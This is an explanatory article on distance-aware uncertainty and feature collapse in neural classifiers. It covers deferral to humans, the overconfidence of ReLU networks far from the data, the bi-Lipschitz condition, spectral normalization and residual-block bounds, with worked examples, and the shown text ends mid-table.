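# Feature collapse and distance-aware uncertainty from a single neural network

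## What must a model be able to tell before it can hand a case to a human?

Distance-aware uncertainty estimation aims to make a neural network's uncertainty increase the farther an input lies from the training data. Many of its methods need only one network and one forward pass, a single run of the input through the network's layers. Their main obstacle is feature collapse, in which a network can map an unfamiliar input to nearly the same internal vector as a familiar one, so that no calculation on the vector can separate the two. Much of the interest in the subject comes from systems that divide work between a model and a person. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which proposed standard tasks and metrics for the field, mentions a medical diagnosis model that keeps answering with high confidence when it should flag the case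 for a human.

### A score, a threshold and a human

In the simplest division of work, the model produces a prediction and an uncertainty score for each case, the operator sets a threshold, and a human takes every case that scores above it. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) traces this approach to a 1970 paper by Chow on classifiers with a reject option. Passing a case to a person or a fallback system is called deferral. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast decision model, writes the same rule with a confidence score instead, so the model returns the predicted class if confidence is at least τ and defers otherwise.

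Coverage is the share of cases the model keeps, and selective risk is the error rate among those. If a model keeps 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 16 of them wrong, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 2%. A stricter threshold lowers coverage, but it lowers selective risk only if wrong predictions tend to have higher uncertainty scores than right ones. If the score ranks cases at random, the human receives a random sample of the workload.

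*On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification* (2026) applies the rule to diatoms, microscopic algae that biologists use as indicators of environmental quality. The images cover 759 taxa. Routine monitoring involves thousands of specimens, and taxonomists are scarce. Selective risk matters here because a misidentified specimen that no taxonomist sees goes into the indices used for ecological assessment.

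One can train the model with "I don't know" as an extra answer, which *GLiDE* distinguishes from deferral because the model learns the behaviour from its training targets. One can also optimize the model and the handover rule together, but *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* notes that this assumes a known accuracy for the human expert. A plain threshold needs neither special training nor a model of the expert, but the decision to hand over a case then depends entirely on the score.

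### Where the score comes from

A neural classifier computes g(h(x)), where the feature extractor h turns an input x into a vector of numbers (the features) and the output layer g turns the features into a prediction. The final step usually converts the output into one probability per class, and the largest probability is the default confidence score. Since g receives only h(x), it cannot use any information that h discards.

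Low confidence can have different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the uncertainty that would remain even if one knew the true probability of every outcome. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data would reduce it. A pet classifier faces aleatoric uncertainty when a blurred photograph could show a cat or a dog, and epistemic uncertainty when the photograph shows an animal that never appeared in training. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the chosen model class and input features.

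Deep ensembles are the usual yardstick for estimating both. The method trains M networks separately from different random starts and averages their predicted probabilities. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, then gives the following split:

- total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction;
- aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the networks' individual entropies;
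- epistemic uncertainty is the difference between them, which measures disagreement.

If two networks choosing between two classes both predict 50/50, the averaged prediction and each network's own prediction have an entropy of 1 bit. The difference, which measures epistemic uncertainty, is zero, so all the uncertainty is attributed to ambiguity in the case. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 100% and the other gives "dog" 100%, the average is again 50/50, but each network's own entropy is zero and the whole bit counts as epistemic. Predictions of 60/40 and 40/60 yield only about 0.03 bits. This illustrates a criticism that Gillis and Trappenberg report, that the measure can understate epistemic uncertainty when the networks' predictions are each uncertain in different ways.

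Training an ensemble of M networks takes M times the computation and storage of one network, and every input needs M forward passes. Five networks is a common choice, with diminishing returns beyond that, according to Gillis and Trappenberg. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, object that if all the members are confidently wrong far from the data, their average is too. Both problems motivate single-pass estimators, also known as deterministic uncertainty methods, which compute a score from one forward pass of one network.

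### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Novelty detection means telling novel inputs, which the literature calls out-of-distribution (OOD), from familiar ones. Error detection means telling wrong predictions from right ones. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples* treated them as two related problems, and they are easy to confuse. A cat-and-dog classifier with four invented scores shows how a model can do well at one and badly at the other.

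| Input | Familiar or novel | Prediction | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo of a dog | Familiar | Dog (right) | 0.1 |
| Blurred photo of a cat | Familiar | Dog (wrong) | 0.3 |
| Infrared photo of a dog | Novel | Dog (right) | 0.8 |
| Photo of a sofa | Novel | Dog (wrong) | 0.9 |

Although the score detects novelty perfectly, a threshold of 0.5 sends the human the infrared dog, which the model classified correctly, and not the blurred cat, which it misclassified.

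Researchers usually measure this with AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When novel inputs are the positives, the score orders all four positive-negative pairs in the table correctly, so AUROC is 1. When wrong predictions are the positives, AUROC falls to 0.75 because one of the four pairs is in the wrong order, with the infrared dog ranked above the blurred cat.

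*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes two problems with using novelty to decide which inputs to reject. The system becomes less available when it rejects novel inputs that the model classifies correctly, and less safe when it accepts familiar inputs that the model classifies wrongly. If "novel" means a class absent from training, the first problem disappears, because the model cannot be right about a class it has no label for, but the second remains.

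The ranking of methods can depend on what a test measures. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared the default confidence score with GradNorm, a gradient-based score, by the share of bad inputs each accepted when set to accept a fixed share of good ones. The default score was 27.54% worse when every ordinary validation image counted as good, but 16.55% better when only correctly classified images did. Similarly, Hofman and colleagues found that a plain single network was highly competitive at avoiding errors but clearly worse than deep ensembles at spotting very unfamiliar images.

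*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) analyzes an idealized case in which a fixed predictor's expected loss on an input is the sum of an aleatoric part, A, and an epistemic part, E. The deferral rule that minimizes selective risk puts its threshold on the total, A + E. A threshold on E alone minimizes regret instead, which is the loss beyond that of the best possible predictor.

How much deferral saves also depends on the human. If the human sees the same blurred photo and does as well as the data allow, their expected loss is A. Deferral then saves (A + E) − A = E, so only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to defer. Deferring to a vet who can examine the animal might save nearly all of A + E. Novelty is therefore one part of a good deferral score, and sometimes the main part, but a system that detects only novelty will fail to defer the blurred cats.

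### Why a good predictor needs to know its own domain

Liu and colleagues argue that even a well-trained classifier needs a separate measure of familiarity to handle novel inputs. They use a minimax analysis, which finds the prediction whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

1. Divide all possible inputs into a domain that the training data represent and everything outside it.
2. Judge predictions by a strictly proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The analysis covers a broad family of these, the Bregman scores, which includes the familiar log and Brier scores. Calibration error would not do, because a model can achieve perfect calibration by ignoring the input and guessing from the overall label frequencies.
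3. Outside the domain there are no data, so let an imaginary opponent, conventionally "nature", choose the label probabilities freely. Nature's choices there have no bearing on the inside, so the two regions separate, and inside the domain the learned prediction stands.
4. Outside the domain, predict every one of the K classes with probability 1/K. Any other prediction gives some class less than 1/K, and nature can pick that class.
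5. Combine the two predictions, weighting each by the probability that the input lies in its region.

The fourth step is easy to check for the log score, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. With ten classes, the uniform prediction always has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3. A prediction that puts 0.91 on one class and 0.01 on each of the others has a loss of about 4.6 if the true class is one of the others. For Bregman scores in general, Liu and colleagues rely on Grünwald and Dawid's 2004 theorem that the maximum-entropy prediction is also the minimax one.

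The result is a formula:

p(y | x) = p(y | x, inside) × P(inside) + (1/K) × P(outside)

If the learned prediction gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 among ten classes, and the input has an even chance of lying inside the domain, the best overall probability for "dog" is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.525. The unique optimal solution depends on the weight P(inside), so a model that can't estimate this weight well can't reach the optimum, however accurate it is on familiar data.

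This argument supports novelty detection, but it rests on the strong assumptions that nature is adversarial and that the classes differ so much in meaning that any mistake is serious. Liu and colleagues point out that this is conservative, because a pickup truck is novel to a classifier that has only the class "truck", yet a non-uniform prediction is sensible for it. The infrared dog is the same kind of case. The minimax rule protects against the worst novel inputs by giving up correct answers on others. The analysis also assumes that the two regions do not overlap. Taken literally, this means every input is either inside or outside and P(inside) is 0 or 1, so intermediate values make sense only as uncertainty about where the boundary is.

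Liu and colleagues prove that good uncertainty requires P(inside), which their theorem takes as given. They present distance awareness as a necessary condition, but distance is only a natural way to estimate P(inside). A probability density fitted to the training data might also work.

### Defining distance awareness

The formal definition dates from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). In the 2022 version, a predictive distribution is distance-aware if one can compute from it some summary of uncertainty u(x), such as its entropy or variance, with

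u(x) = v(d(x, X))

where X is the training domain, v is a monotonic function and d(x, X) is the mean distance from x to the training data. The definition asks only that one such summary exist. A model can have another that tracks ambiguity between classes, and Liu and colleagues recommend treating distance to the training data and distance to the decision boundary as equally important. They suggest the boundary for finding ambiguous cases when test data resemble training data, and the training data for safety-critical uses where the inputs are likely to shift.

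Mean distance to the training data can be smaller in an empty region than at the training points themselves. For example, if the data form three tight, equally large clusters at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, the empty centre is 0.577 from every corner, so its mean distance is 0.577. A training point at a corner is at distance 0 from its own cluster and 1 from the other two, a mean of 0.667. Any u that rises with mean distance must therefore be lower at the empty centre than at the training points. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) states the definition with squared distances, which widens the discrepancy. Mean squared distance is always smallest at the data's centre of gravity, whether or not any data lie there.

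*Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2025) uses the distance to the nearest training point, which Liu and colleagues do not.

| Distance to the data | Empty centre | Training point |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.577 | 0.667 |
| Mean squared | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Nearest training point | 0.577 | 0 |

The nearest-point version also fits Liu and colleagues' classic example, a Gaussian process, whose variance grows away from the observed points. With their kernel and one noise-free observation at each corner, the variance is 0 at the corners and about 0.03 at the centre, which is sensible but violates the definition as written. The two versions broadly agree far outside all the clusters. They conflict in the gaps between clusters, where a classifier with several well-separated classes has much of its empty space.

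A nearest-point definition is also easy to test. Ataei and colleagues sample test points and count how often uncertainty rises in the direction away from the nearest training point. In a follow-up, *Draining Fictitious Knots*, Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2026) found a flaw in their own estimator, which had handled each input coordinate separately. Given training points at (−1, 0) and (1, 2), part of its error bound also dropped to zero at (−1, 2) and (1, 0), which are two units from the nearest training point. One weakness of the definition itself is that a single stray training example makes its surroundings count as familiar, just as a thousand examples would.

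Neither version specifies which distance to use between two individual inputs. Liu and colleagues ask for a "suitable" metric, one that reflects meaning. For sentences, that means measuring similarity of content, not the number of edited words. Adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while noise can alter every pixel of a photograph without changing its subject. The minimax argument doesn't determine which distance to use, and a network that measures the wrong one can satisfy the definition and still miss the inputs that a human ought to see.

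## Why do standard classifiers miss unfamiliar inputs?

A standard classifier can be confident about a novel input for two reasons, which need separate fixes. Its output layer may assign high confidence to features unlike any in the training data, or its feature extractor may map the novel input to the same features as a familiar one.

### Confidence depends on the boundary

The output layer computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits f₁ to f_K into probabilities:

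p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit leaves them unchanged. Confidence is high when one logit is much larger than the others, which happens when the input lies far on one class's side of the decision boundary, even if there is no training data there.

Take inputs with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and two equally common classes. Both follow normal distributions with unit covariance, one centred at (0, 0) and the other at (4, 0). The best possible classifier compares the two densities, and when it does so the second coordinate cancels:

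log [p(first class) / p(second class)] = 8 − 4x₁

The boundary runs along x₁ = 2, and the classifier is right 97.7% of the time.

| Input | Distance to nearest class mean | Log odds | Probability of first class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 8 | 99.97% |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 4 | 98.2% |
| (−4, 0) | 4 | 24 | over 99.99999999% |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 8 | 99.97% |

Only about one in 3,000 members of the first class lies 4 or more units from the class mean. Yet the classifier gives (−4, 0) the highest confidence in the table, and gives (0, 4) the same confidence as the mean.

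If the input (0, 4) belongs to one of the two classes, 99.97% is the correct probability that it belongs to the first. But the input may belong to neither. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) centre their criticism on this problem in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, arguing that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label applies, not whether the input came from the training distribution.

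### ReLU networks far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of neural networks has the same problem, despite being more flexible than a straight line. The family covers networks built from linear operations and ReLUs (units that replace negative numbers with zero), including the usual convolutional and residual designs. The proof has four steps.

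1. Fix which ReLUs output zero and which pass their input through. The whole network then reduces to a linear function plus a constant. There are finitely many such patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many regions, each convex and each with its own linear function.
2. Multiply an input x by a growing factor α, so that it travels outward along a straight ray. A ray cannot re-enter a convex region after leaving it, and there are only finitely many regions, so from some point on the ray stays in one of them.
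3. In that last region the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of every other class, by a gap that grows in proportion to α.
4. As the gaps grow without limit, the softmax probability of that class approaches 1.

This holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical coefficients v_k in a region. A normally trained network very likely meets this condition. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all logits by a constant, does not help, because the gap between logits still grows without limit after the division.

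Some other classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, become uncertain far from their training data. Each logit in such a network is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from individual training points. Far from all of these points, the logits approach zero and each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues proved this too, and called getting a similar guarantee for neural networks an important open problem.

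Pixel values have limits, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely, as the theorem assumes. To see how much the theorem matters in practice, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (house numbers). When they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, at least 98.7% of the images on every dataset still got more than 95% confidence.

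Ordinary unfamiliar images cause a milder version of the problem. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 0.949 on its own test images and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, and ranking images by confidence separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.850. The theorem alone cannot explain the high confidence on house numbers, because these photographs have normal pixel values and are not far along any ray. When Hein and colleagues also trained the network to give uniform predictions on deliberately difficult noise, its confidence on house numbers fell to 0.263. Its confidence stayed at 0.764 on photographs from CIFAR-100, which resemble the training images more closely.

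A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), adds an extra class that provably dominates the original classes far from the data. This addresses the theorem's limiting case, but any output layer can only respond to distance in feature space.

### Feature collapse

Suppose that, in the two-class example, the feature extractor passes both coordinates on unchanged. Flagging every input more than 3.5 units from the nearest class mean would then catch both odd points in the table, (−4, 0) and (0, 4), but would also flag about 0.2% of familiar inputs. The softmax layer is overconfident, but the features still contain the information another score could use to detect these points.

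Suppose the feature extractor now keeps only the first coordinate, so h(x) = x₁. Accuracy is still 97.7%, because the best classifier doesn't depend on the second coordinate. But (0, 4) now has the feature 0, the same as the first class mean, so its measured distance from that class is zero. A probability density fitted to the features also has its peak for the first class at this point. The same is true of (0, 4,000).

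In the extreme form of feature collapse, two clearly different inputs have exactly the same features. A novel input can also be missed if its features merely fall within the normal spread of a class's features, because a score sensitive enough to flag it would also flag much of that class.

A classifier should map some different inputs, such as two photographs of the same cat in different light, to similar features. Collapse becomes a problem when it removes the differences that distinguish a novel input from familiar ones.

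The training loss does not prevent this. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, so it falls only when the network gets better at telling the training classes apart. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) show the effect in a linear model in *Beyond the Class Subspace*. Each input is the sum of a class signal along one direction and noise that is independent of the class. The model multiplies the input by a matrix A to get features, and the features by weights w to get a logit. Training minimizes the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the size of A and w. Any part of A that responds to directions without class signal increases the penalty without reducing the cross-entropy, so it is zero at the optimum. A novel input that differs from the training data only in those directions therefore gets the same features as a familiar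 one.

The two-class example fits this model, with x₂ as the direction that training removes. The argument holds only if the noise in x₂ is uncorrelated with the noise in x₁. If the two were correlated, the best classifier would use a mixture of both coordinates, and training would remove a different direction. Without the penalty, keeping x₂ doesn't change the loss, so traces of it may survive from the random starting weights.

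Deep networks are not linear, but ordinary training can also make them insensitive to differences between inputs. Yang and colleagues point to data augmentation, in which random crops and colour changes train the network to ignore style. They also point to the output layer, which has one row of weights per class, so most feature directions receive no training signal. The third factor they cite is neural collapse, a late-training state in which each class's features shrink to a point.

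### Demonstrations

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, trained networks on a task close to the two-class example. The classes are two Gaussian blobs in the plane. Around them lies a grid of unrelated points, one of which carries a star, and the figure shows where each point lands in feature space. An unconstrained network squeezes the plane almost onto a single line, and the star moves from an empty area to a place on top of one class. A network with residual connections and spectral normalization, which limits how strongly each layer can stretch its input, roughly keeps the points' relative distances.

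The blobs show collapse but do not separate it from overconfidence in the output layer. Liu and colleagues separate the two by comparing four versions of a six-layer residual network, which combine ordinary or spectrally normalized hidden layers with an ordinary or Gaussian process output layer. They train the networks on "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, and use a further group of points as the novel class.

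| Hidden layers | Ordinary output layer | Gaussian process output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | DNN: familiar and novel points land close together | DNN-GP: still confident away from the data, especially near the novel class |
| Spectrally normalized | DNN-SN: better features, but still confident away from the data | SNGP: low confidence away from the data |

Neither repair is enough alone. DNN-SN's features would support a good score, but its output layer doesn't make use of them. DNN-GP's output layer responds to distance, but the distances it receives are wrong. The comparison changes only one part at a time, which isolates each part's effect, but it uses a two-dimensional toy dataset. The feature plots are also less conclusive than the confidence maps because they use t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane without preserving distances faithfully.

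In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) used images and included ambiguous ones. Their familiar data, Dirty-MNIST, combine ordinary MNIST digits with digits that have several plausible labels. Their novel data, Fashion-MNIST, are small pictures of clothing. They compared softmax entropy, which is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, with the density of the features under a distribution fitted to the training features.

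Softmax entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but its values for clothing spanned the whole range, so no threshold could identify the clothing. Feature density did not depend on the classifier's boundaries, but it also failed with two older network designs, LeNet and VGG-16, because the densities of digits and clothing overlapped. With a spectrally normalized ResNet-18, the two sets of densities separated.

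This looks like collapse in the older networks. But the comparison changes both the architecture and the normalization, so it cannot show which of them helped. ResNets have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so carry differences between inputs forward. Mukhoti and colleagues note that these connections alone make a network more sensitive to changes in its input.

### Why ordinary testing does not reveal the problem

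A test set normally comes from the same source as the training set, so accuracy on it depends only on how the network treats familiar inputs. Two networks that agree on those inputs get the same accuracy, however much they differ on unfamiliar ones. In the two-class example, a classifier can reach 97.7% accuracy with either the extractor that keeps both coordinates or the one that discards x₂. Calibration measured on the same test set doesn't show how the network treats unfamiliar inputs either.

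A network can classify accurately and still fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. In experiments by van Amersfoort and colleagues, a network with a Gaussian process output layer classified CIFAR-10 with 93.6% accuracy, but its AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from house numbers was 0.498, no better than guessing. With a constrained feature extractor, the same method reached 95.7% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.959. Here too, the architecture changed along with the constraint, from VGG-19 to a wide residual network, and the Gaussian process training objective itself encourages collapse, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence about standard classifiers.

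Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, make the same point with two small networks that both reached about 99% accuracy on the two moons dataset. In a two-dimensional projection of the features, the classes overlapped for only one of the networks. They interpret the overlap as feature collapse and conclude that test accuracy alone can never detect it. The conclusion is right, but the projection is weak evidence for it because it shows only the two training classes and no novel inputs. A network with 99% accuracy must also be separating those classes somewhere in its full feature space, even though they overlap in the projection.

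A network's confidence on a few novel inputs is also an unreliable test of whether it recognizes unfamiliar inputs, because that confidence changes from one training run to the next. Mukhoti and colleagues trained five networks on a problem with one input variable. All five had high softmax entropy where the training labels were ambiguous, but in the gap without training data, some had high entropy and others low.

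A slight change to the two-class example shows how this happens. Suppose two training runs end with log odds of 8 − 4x₁ + 0.2x₂ and 8 − 4x₁ − 0.2x₂. Familiar inputs rarely have an x₂ outside the range −3 to 3, so the last term hardly matters, and both classifiers are still right 97.7% of the time. We could not distinguish them with a modest training set. At (0, 40), however, the first classifier has log odds of 16 and gives the first class a probability of 99.99999%, while the second has log odds of 0 and gives it 50%.

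An ensemble containing both would register the disagreement, but an ensemble whose members had all discarded x₂ would not.

Mukhoti and colleagues turn this into a proposition about single networks. Suppose an ensemble's averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit for both a picture of a shoe and an ambiguous digit. Disagreement between members accounts for 0.6 bits on the shoe and 0.1 bits on the digit. The members' own entropies must then average 0.4 bits on the shoe and 0.9 bits on the digit, so at least one member is more certain about the shoe than about the digit. Someone who trains only one network cannot know in advance whether it will behave like that member.

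Testing for collapse therefore requires inputs that training has not covered. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) proposes a test for certifying systems in fields such as aviation, which withholds a section of the training data and then verifies that it does not collapse at evaluation. This is practical, but it tests only the kind of novelty that someone thought to withhold.

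### Lost and hidden differences in modern networks

A detector may miss a novel input because the network's features don't distinguish it from familiar inputs, or because the detector fails to pick up a difference that the features do contain. To tell these cases apart, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and fitted a linear classifier to each network's features using labelled examples of both familiar and novel images. No real detector has such labels, so the result approximates the best that a feature-based method could do. On difficult sets of novel images, even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups. When it used features from the largest DINOv2 model, a vision network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on one such set was still below 0.95, where 1 means perfect separation.

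A curved boundary might separate features that the linear oracle's flat one cannot, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the shortfall irreducible. In their smaller experiment, which is easier to interpret, they gave pictures of dogs to a ResNet-18 trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The training task had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats'. A distance-based score reached an AUROC of 0.537.

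However, much of the error in Li and colleagues' ImageNet tests came instead from irrelevant feature directions, which obscured the difference between familiar and novel images. When they kept only the directions most useful for detecting a particular set of novel images, the AUROC of the distance score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection of others worse, so nobody could have chosen them without knowing which novel images to expect.

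*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found a similar gap in 19 test settings, using measurements of how a network's features respond to internal perturbations. A linear reader with labels for the novel class reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without labels closed the gap. For a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, the AUROC was 0.882 with labels and 0.51 to 0.60 without. The paper also describes a result that could be mistaken for collapse. On a set of scanned documents, a distance score separated memos from the other classes with an AUROC of only 0.555, because the network had trained on memos and they were not novel. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.937.

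Collapse should be worst when all the training images are of one kind. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that a network trained on such images must discard the features that identify that kind. For example, if every training image shows stained tissue, the presence of stained tissue doesn't help predict an image's class, so a representation that keeps only the information needed to predict the labels will discard it. Their proof assumes perfect compression, which real training may not achieve.

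The test used a ResNet-50 trained on slides of colon tissue. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tissue images that each score flags as novel when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the novel images. The last column uses features from a DINOv2 model that was never trained on the slides.

| Novel images | Softmax confidence | Distance to class centres, same network | Distance to nearest neighbours, untouched DINOv2 |
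|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 3.3% | 16.7% | 0.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 38.2% | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 63.5% | 15.6% | 0.1% |
| Textures | 96.1% | 13.2% | 0.0% |

The classifier's confidence is a poor way to detect digits, even though they look nothing like tissue slides, as the last column confirms. The middle columns come from the same network, and changing the score cuts the false alarms for textures from 96.1% to 13.2%. Most of that failure therefore arose in the output layer, and the features had kept much of the information needed to detect textures. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that single-domain training removes such information completely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the information directly, and that a network could hold plenty of it and still detect unfamiliar inputs poorly.

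Their 2026 paper measures the effective rank of the features. The calculation splits the variance of the training features among perpendicular directions and takes the exponential of the entropy of the shares. Ten directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 10, and a single dominant direction gives a value near 1. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but after training on six classes of colon tissue, their effective rank was about 5.2. On six of eight datasets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 per class. Rock photographs, which vary greatly within each class, were an exception at about 62 per class.

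A low effective rank describes only the training images, so it doesn't by itself show feature collapse. A novel input could still produce features in a direction that familiar inputs don't use. Yang and colleagues checked this by measuring how much of each feature vector lies outside the main class directions. On the six low-rank datasets, this portion was larger on average for novel images than for familiar ones in 28 of 30 train-test splits. The features therefore usually retain some trace of novelty, but in directions that have little variance and barely affect ordinary distances.

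Starting from a network with rich, varied features does not prevent the loss of that variety. Yang and colleagues trained DINOv2, which has such features, further on a single kind of image with cross-entropy alone. The effective rank of its features fell from epoch to epoch, while false alarms generally rose.

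## Can a network be trained to preserve distances between inputs?

Training can limit how much a network shrinks or stretches distances, but a network whose features have fewer dimensions than its inputs cannot preserve every distance. Much of the work on preventing feature collapse aims for a bi-Lipschitz map, which changes every distance by a factor between two fixed limits.

### The bi-Lipschitz condition

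A feature extractor h is bi-Lipschitz if two constants, 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂, satisfy

L₁ d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ d(x, x′)

for every pair of inputs x and x′, where d is the distance between inputs and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If L₁ is 0.5 and L₂ is 2, two inputs that are 4 units apart have features between 2 and 8 units apart.

The lower bound rules out exact collapse, and the extractor that keeps only x₁ in the two-class example violates it. The upper bound ensures that a slight change to an input moves its features only slightly. A detector that measures distance in feature space needs both, because without the upper bound it can flag a familiar input as unfamiliar after a trivial change.

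The ratio L₂/L₁, known as the distortion, affects how reliably such a detector ranks inputs. Suppose a novel input is at distance A from its nearest training point, and a familiar input is at distance B from its own. In feature space, the novel input is at least L₁A from every training point, and the familiar input is at most L₂B from its nearest one. The condition therefore guarantees the right ranking only if A/B is greater than L₂/L₁. With L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 2, the guarantee requires the novel input to be more than four times as far from the training data as the familiar one.

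### Penalizing the gradient

DUQ (Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification), a method from 2020, adds a penalty to the training loss that is meant to enforce both bounds. At each training input, the penalty grows with the square of the difference between a fixed target and the length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes as the input moves. The penalty therefore rises when the network is too flat as well as when it is too steep.

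This is easy to implement, but it is only a soft constraint, so training can still produce a network that is not bi-Lipschitz. Van Amersfoort and colleagues report that its stability and effectiveness depend on how heavily the loss weights it. Liu and colleagues found that it can destabilize the training of deep residual networks and restrict them too much on harder tasks such as CIFAR-100.

A network can still collapse features when its gradient penalty is zero. For example, the function f(x) = x₁ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so it incurs no penalty when the target is 1, yet it discards x₂ completely. This can happen because the gradient's length measures only how fast the function changes in its steepest direction.

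*Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) uses a penalty aimed at both bounds and activation functions that preserve differences. A leaky ReLU, for example, keeps a small positive slope for negative values, which an ordinary ReLU maps to zero. The paper also lists softplus and ELU as suitable, but their slopes approach zero for very negative values, so the slopes have a positive lower bound only over a limited range of inputs.

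### Spectral normalization

The more common approach limits the weights directly. The largest singular value of a matrix W, or its spectral norm, is the greatest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Spectral normalization keeps it below a chosen bound c by repeating three operations during training:

1. Multiply a vector v by W and then by its transpose, and rescale the result to length 1. Repeating this operation, called power iteration, turns v towards the direction that W stretches most.
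2. Estimate the spectral norm as λ̂ = ‖Wv‖.
3. If λ̂ is greater than c, replace W with cW/λ̂. Otherwise, leave W unchanged.

Suppose W multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5. If v starts with equal components, one round of power iteration estimates the larger factor as 2.999. With c = 0.9, rescaling reduces the two factors to about 0.9 and 0.15, so the second coordinate, which W already shrank, shrinks further. Spectral normalization alone therefore limits stretching but can make collapse worse. The residual connection protects against collapse because the combined map x + Wx, with the rescaled W, multiplies the coordinates by 1.9 and 1.15.

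A convolution is also a linear map, but its full matrix is very large. van Amersfoort and colleagues apply power iteration exactly to fully connected layers and to convolutions that operate on one pixel at a time. For larger convolutions, they use an approximation that never exceeds the true spectral norm. If the approximation is below the true norm, the rescaled layer can still stretch some differences by more than c.

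Batch normalization, a standard component, causes a bigger problem. It divides each channel of features by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned factor γ. Its Lipschitz constant, the most it can stretch any distance, is therefore the largest value of |γ|/√variance over the channels. In trained residual networks, van Amersfoort and colleagues found constants of up to about 12, and 95% of the channels had a value above 1. Liu and colleagues' SNGP normalizes the convolutions but not these layers, so a convolution with a spectral norm of 0.9 followed by batch normalization with a constant of 12 could stretch a difference by up to 10.8 times. Van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore rescale γ as well, which bounds the stretching of the whole network.

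### What residual blocks guarantee

A residual block adds its input to the output of a branch g, so f(x) = x + g(x). If g is α-Lipschitz with α below 1, meaning it multiplies every distance by at most α, then the block preserves distances.

1. For two inputs x and y, f(x) − f(y) = (x − y) + (g(x) − g(y)).
2. The second bracket has a length of at most α‖x − y‖.
3. At worst, it points in the opposite direction to the first bracket and cancels part of it, which leaves at least (1 − α)‖x − y‖. At the other extreme, it points in the same direction, and the total is (1 + α)‖x − y‖.
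4. Each further block can multiply the distance by the same factors again, so after n blocks the distance has changed by a factor between (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ.

Liu and colleagues use this result to justify SNGP. They allow α = 1, but α must be less than 1, because g(x) = −x is 1-Lipschitz and makes the block map every input to zero. The result also requires the inputs and features to have the same number of dimensions.

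Even where it applies, the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. These are the limits for 12 blocks:

| α | Smallest factor | Largest factor | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 | 11 |
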